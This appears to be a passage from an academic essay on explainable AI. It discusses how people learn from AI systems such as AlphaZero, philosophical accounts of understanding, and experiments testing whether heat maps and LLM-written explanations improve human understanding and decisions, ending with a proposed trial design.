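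In the all-human groups, one person out of 600 discovered the strategy, and it spread to four others. In the mixed groups it spread at once. It lasted through every generation in 9 of the 15 mixed groups, long after the machines were gone, and died out in the other six. Since the groups differed only in whether they started with machines, practice can't explain the result.

The players also wrote down how they approached the game, but the researchers didn't pass these notes on. In the mixed groups, about 30–50% of people in each generation mentioned accepting losses on purpose, so many people who had only watched and copied moves could state the principle afterwards. The others may have used the strategy without being able to describe it, or may not have learned it.

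That was possible because the principle is so simple. Anyone who has paid for a course in the hope of a better job has accepted a loss now for a gain later. The machine applied this familiar idea in a game where people rarely try it. AlphaZero's ideas are much more likely to be concepts that only the machine had, but there is much weaker evidence that anyone learned them.

Brinkmann and colleagues contrast their game with AlphaFold, which they say has not yet given people new intuitions about how proteins fold. They class its discoveries as unlearnable. This goes too far, because the lack of new intuitions so far doesn't show that people can't learn them. One could also have called AlphaZero's chess unlearnable before anyone chose the positions to teach it with.

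### Understanding without an explanation

The grandmasters and the players in the mixed groups learned from examples. Nobody told them what makes a move good in general. Páez argues that people can gain understanding this way, and that philosophers have tied understanding too closely to explanation. His examples include an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system. A person who watches one can understand why planets sometimes seem to move backwards across the sky, perhaps better than from a written account, though she may be unable to put her understanding into words. A subway map distorts distances but makes the network easier to understand. Darwin used an analogy with the breeding of farm animals to help readers see how natural selection could work.

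Páez's logic student is the closest match to the chess players. At first she can follow the rules only in cases like the worked examples in her textbook. Her understanding gradually depends less on those examples as she gets better at applying the rules to other cases. The last set of chess puzzles tested whether the players could also apply what they had learned to new cases, since the positions were new.

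Páez also thinks that someone who understands a thing can say what would happen if it were different. He doubts that people can learn to do this by changing a model's inputs and watching the outputs, because he says the generalisations they reach are very weakly supported. A grandmaster has an advantage because she knows all the rules of chess. She can put the pawn back on h7, work through the queen sacrifice again and find that it fails. AlphaZero's sequences also show what follows from each move, which is part of the reason for playing it. She can therefore come to understand a good deal about the position (in Oh's terms, phenomenon understanding) while learning nothing about how the network found the move (model understanding).

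The experiment has all four elements that Oh's account of mediated understanding requires, from the program's behaviour to a test. But no explanation passed between the machine and the people. The vector v approximates something in the network, so it could count as Oh's p*, but the players never saw it. The researchers used it to choose positions, and the players had to form the idea themselves.

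It seems better for Oh to accept that explanations are only one of the things that can carry knowledge from a model to a person than to call a well-chosen set of examples a kind of explanation. Páez warns that if anything that helps people understand is an explanation, the word no longer means much. Calling examples explanations would also fit badly with bounded factivity, because a chess position isn't true or false, and nobody can say where the concept behind these puzzles stops applying. Oh would have to change little in his account, since it relies mostly on testing, and people can test what they learn from examples too.

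Examples still need their own standard, because a set of examples can mislead even when each one is accurate. If a student sees only positions in which sacrificing the queen works, she will sacrifice her queen too often. Whoever chooses the examples has to include cases where the idea fails and test the learner on both kinds.

An eye doctor could learn in much the same way from retinal photographs that a network has sorted by sex. This may be possible, since ophthalmologists and non-experts in the Vancouver work got better at seeing a sex difference. But a grandmaster who has learned an idea from AlphaZero can use the rules of chess to work out on the board why it succeeds. The doctor has no equivalent of those rules, so even once she could tell the photographs apart, she would still have to study eyes to find out why they differ.

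## Whether explanations improve people's understanding in experiments

An eye doctor who has learned to tell men's retinal photographs from women's can prove it by sorting new ones. Checking whether an explanation has helped her understand the network or the eye is harder, and most researchers don't try. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) reports that, of 18,254 papers found in a search, only 128 included any evaluation with people. When researchers do evaluate explanations with people, they often just ask them whether they understood. Many of the measures of understanding that *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists are questionnaire items such as "Explanations are easily understandable".

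Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, recommend testing what people can do. They group these abilities into six kinds: recognising what an output means, assessing whether it is acceptable, predicting what the system will do, intervening to get a different result, explaining how the system works, and designing such a system. Different people need different abilities. If hiring software ranks an applicant too low for an interview, she needs to assess the ranking to find out whether it was fair, and to know what to change in her application to do better next time.

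Such tests can go wrong in two ways. A person may understand something that she can't put into words, or she may repeat an explanation that she hasn't grasped. Speith and colleagues think careful testers can catch the second problem, for example by asking her to rephrase the explanation or predict a range of new cases. They accept that abilities may be only a sign of understanding. But a person's own rating of her understanding is a worse sign, because it doesn't distinguish understanding from the feeling of understanding.

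All six abilities concern the AI system, so testing them measures model understanding. To measure phenomenon understanding, researchers have to ask the same sort of questions about the world, such as what would happen to the optic disc if a patient's hormone levels changed.

### What an explanation can teach on its own

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, sorted the tests in 32 earlier studies by what they measured. Suppose people see the profiles of criminal defendants, along with a model that predicts who will reoffend. A researcher can ask them to guess what the model will predict, to say whether its prediction is wrong, or to predict for themselves who will reoffend. The first question is about the model's decision boundary, the line between the cases it labels one way and those it labels the other. The third is about the task's true boundary.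 In Oh's letters, these are h* and f, and the model's error on a case x is

z(x) = 1 if h*(x) ≠ f(x), and 0 otherwise

Chen and colleagues proved two results about people who know nothing about the task. If they can't see the model's output, an explanation can help them predict it, because both come from the same model. Once they can see the output, an explanation derived from the model alone can't help them spot the model's errors or get closer to the truth. The proof assumes that the output is the best prediction the model can give. The explanation adds no evidence about the world, so these people do best to copy the output every time.

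One example is an alien who has to sort articles by topic without knowing any human language. If an explanation highlights the word "basketball", the alien can learn that the model puts articles with this string of symbols under sports, but still can't tell whether they belong there.

The second result has a limit, because an explanation may show that a case was a close call. If the model is wrong more often on close calls, this gives even the alien a reason to be less sure, though not a reason to choose the other answer.

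People who know something about the task may also see that the model relied on something irrelevant, or that it got a relationship backwards, as it would if it treated education as a cause of crime. They may learn something new, too. One model for detecting fake hotel reviews relied on the word "Chicago", which seems irrelevant at first. The fake reviews in its data came from paid writers describing Chicago hotels, and people who invent a stay tend to leave out specifics such as the street or neighbourhood. A reader who works this out has a hypothesis about how people lie, which she could test on fake reviews of hotels in other cities.

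This supports Oh's decision to list knowledge of the field as a separate element of mediated understanding. It also anticipates part of Oh and Jin's argument, since a perfectly faithful explanation still comes from the model alone.

Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 242 people judged whether someone earned more than $50,000, given the person's age, education and a prediction the researchers had made up. The 106 people who saw the labels "feature A" and "feature B" instead of "age" and "education" agreed with the predictions 70.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the others. Explanations had a smaller effect. Among 70 people who expected education to matter more than age, agreement with the same predictions was 90.7% when the explanation highlighted education and 83.6% when it highlighted age. Because the experiment measured agreement rather than accuracy, it shows that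 people use their own knowledge to judge explanations, but not whether they judge them well.

### Learning from a heat map of known accuracy

With a real network, nobody knows exactly how faithful a heat map is. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, avoided this problem by simulating everything. They drew wiggly curves, each with a peak or a valley hidden at a random place. A simulated AI put curves with a peak in class A and curves with a valley in class B. A heat map marked the part of the curve that decided the class but did not show what to look for there, much as a heat map that marks the optic disc does not show a doctor what to look for in it.

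Each of 200 people practised on 20 curves, learning the AI's answer after each guess, and then predicted its answers for 20 more, where random guessing would be right half the time. Baer and colleagues varied whether the marked region covered all or only part of the peak or valley.

| Share of the marked region that was correct | Predictions that were right | People who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
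| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

People's accuracy was about three quarters of a standard deviation lower with maps that were 70% correct than with perfect maps. The difference between 85% correct and perfect maps could be due to chance. With perfect maps, some people did very well while others scored near chance level. Nobody in the bottom two groups got more than 75% right.

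Even with a perfect heat map, only 14 of 51 people could describe the pattern the AI was detecting. Some predicted its answers well but described the wrong pattern, so a good score on one ability doesn't guarantee a good score on another. Every group in the experiment had a heat map, but other people's scores show how hard the patterns were to find, so the perfect maps clearly helped some people.

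Bounded factivity would require telling participants how far off the maps might be, but nobody did. At 70% correctness, the marked region was off by only 9 points on a 200-point curve, so someone who knew this could have looked slightly to either side of the marked region. Adding a group that received the same faulty maps with a warning about the size of the error would have been a direct test of Oh's standard.

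### Explanations and better decisions

Most trials test whether explanations improve people's decisions. The fairest comparison is with people who see only the AI's answer, because the answer alone often helps a lot. According to *Explain To Decide* (2023), an earlier meta-analysis of 44 studies from nine papers found that people did better with an AI and its explanations than without help, but not significantly better than with the AI's output alone.

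Reviews can look more favourable when they don't separate the effect of explanations from the effect of the AI's answers. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that explainable AI improved clinicians' diagnoses in 23 of 34 studies. One of its examples is a rise from 82.5% to 88.5% in neurosurgical diagnosis with AI help that included heat maps. The AI's answers could account for much of that gain.

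In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered hard questions in three steps. They were right 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after seeing an explanation as well. The AI was right about 76% of the time, so people would have done much better by copying it. The test statistics imply that only about 27 people took part.

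Explanations seem more useful when they contain information that people don't already have. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments. All three kinds of explanation improved decisions about whether a text was deceptive, which people find hard to judge. They did little for decisions about whether a text was positive or negative, because they contained almost nothing new to readers.

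### Explanations written by language models

A language model can explain an answer in fluent prose, which more people can follow than a list of scores. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether such explanations improve decisions. They asked 320 people to predict either a person's income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and three quarters also saw its explanation, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Each participant made 20 decisions and learned the right answer after each one.

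The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy and accounted for only about 1% of the variation in it. They did affect how often people followed the AI, and people given neutral explanations followed it significantly more often than people who saw only the prediction. In an unplanned analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong.

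The best recent evidence that explanations can help comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases, each with a scan and a short description. One group worked without AI. The other three saw GPT-4's diagnosis alone, its five most likely diagnoses with brief reasons, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Those who saw the step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI (95% interval 5.3 to 19.2), and 7.2 points higher than those who saw the diagnosis alone (0.3 to 14.2).

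Part of the second gain may come from GPT-4 giving better answers. It was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it didn't. In cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, the reasoning made no significant difference. Spitzer and colleagues point out that this comparison leaves out the cases where AI help mattered most. The advantage remained in another analysis that adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right.

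They think the reasoning helped radiologists to recognise GPT-4's mistakes, but their figures don't show this clearly. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time with the reasoning, and between 25% and 31% without any explanation. They did worse with the lists of five, choosing the first diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases where it was wrong. GPT-4 made its mistakes on different cases in each format, so all these comparisons are rough.

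Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, chose a task in which participants could hardly check the answers. Five groups of 25 people who had finished high school judged a model's answers to very hard exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Half of the answers were wrong.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
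|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The model's written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

According to the paper's abstract, written reasoning and arguments for an answer make people accept it whether or not it is right. But in the paper's table, written reasoning left the acceptance of wrong answers almost unchanged, and the argument for the answer raised it by only about four percentage points. With groups this small, a difference of seven points could easily be chance, so the apparent benefit of seeing both sides is uncertain too. There is better support for the rise of almost 15 points in the acceptance of right answers. Palod and colleagues also describe a 2025 study in which Sunnie Kim and others found that explanations made people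 rely more on both right and wrong answers, while showing sources reduced their reliance on wrong ones.

Participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the arguments in favour and only 56.5% of the written reasoning. A different model had written the arguments after the first one had already answered, so the explanations rated most helpful had the weakest connection to how the AI reached its answer.

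Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) propose explanations of this kind in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*. An AI system would explain to a nurse why a recommendation makes sense, in terms of her patient and her profession, and would put plausibility in context ahead of exhaustive detail where appropriate. They based their design principles on theory and on interviews with six nursing staff and six AI experts, and haven't yet tested whether the approach improves understanding. If its medical claims are correct, such an explanation could help a nurse understand her patient. But it would be testimony about the world, and it need not approximate the first model in the way Oh's p* does.

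### The feeling of understanding

People overrate their understanding of machines much simpler than neural networks. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people felt they knew how things like zippers worked, but their confidence fell sharply when they had to explain them in detail. They called this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes a similar finding about AI. In 2021 Michael Chromik and colleagues showed people explanations of a model, and the people felt they understood it but did poorly when they had to predict its decisions in new cases.

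*Perceived System Predictability* (2026) reports a related result for a system that judged whether sentences were positive or negative. When the researchers added noise to the system's estimates for individual words, people became worse at predicting its answers but felt it was as predictable as before. The researchers suggest that people mistook their own opinion of each sentence for insight into the system. If so, the knowledge that Chen and colleagues consider necessary can also give people the illusion that they understand the system.

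Explanations can strengthen people's feeling that they understand. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), adding a language model's commentary to charts that explained a model raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, and their trust by 0.26. The meta-analysis *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025) also finds a positive link between explainability and trust, though it varies widely between studies. These results don't show whether the extra confidence is justified. In the curve experiment, higher ratings of the explanations went with better predictions only when the heat maps were fully correct, so the ratings were not a useful guide to how well people predicted when the maps contained errors.

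A trial can show that explanations make the illusion of understanding worse only if it measures both people's sense of understanding and their ability, with and without an explanation. The three-step experiment comes close, because people became more confident while the explanation left their accuracy about the same. But it measured their confidence in a decision rather than in their understanding of a system, and the sample was small. It is well established that people's sense of understanding can exceed their ability, but less certain that explanations usually widen the gap.

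### A trial for scientists

These trials are strong evidence against assuming that an explanation will improve someone's decisions. Oh's account doesn't rely on that assumption. It concerns people who know their field, use the explanation to form a hypothesis and then test it. Most of the participants were members of the public making quick decisions about single cases. The radiologists knew their field but couldn't order another scan to test a hypothesis. The chess grandmasters were also experts, but their study had no control group.

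Few trials let people learn from their mistakes. The meta-analysis *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) found ten studies that gave people feedback during the main task, and nearly all of those tasks were classification or prediction. These tasks are unlike spending a month measuring optic discs to find out whether a guess was right.

The results still matter for scientists. An eye doctor who feels that a heat map has explained the difference between men's and women's eyes may not bother to measure anything. Even if she does, she may test a worse hypothesis than she could have found without the map.

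A trial that fits the account would give scientists the same network and the same budget for new measurements, and randomly vary what else they receive. One group would get only the network's outputs. Another would get faithful heat maps, and a third would get the same maps with a clear statement of their limits. A fourth would get decoys that look equally convincing, such as maps from a network trained on shuffled labels. The scientists would write down their hypotheses before testing them, and the main result would be the share of those hypotheses that held up in new patients.

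The trial would have to be fairly large. If 20% of hypotheses held up without explanations and 30% with them, the researchers would need about 290 hypotheses in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each scientist contributed five hypotheses, each group would need roughly 60 scientists, or more if one person's hypotheses tend to succeed or fail together.

A cheaper version could use science students and an artificial world like the curves, with known causes and a misleading cue that the network has learned to use. The students could change one thing at a time and see what happened. At the end, they would predict the results of changes that nobody had tried, first in the network's output and then in the world. The first test would measure model understanding, and the second would measure phenomenon understanding. If students with decoy maps did as well on the second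 test as students with faithful ones, their understanding of the world would have come from the experiments rather than the explanations.
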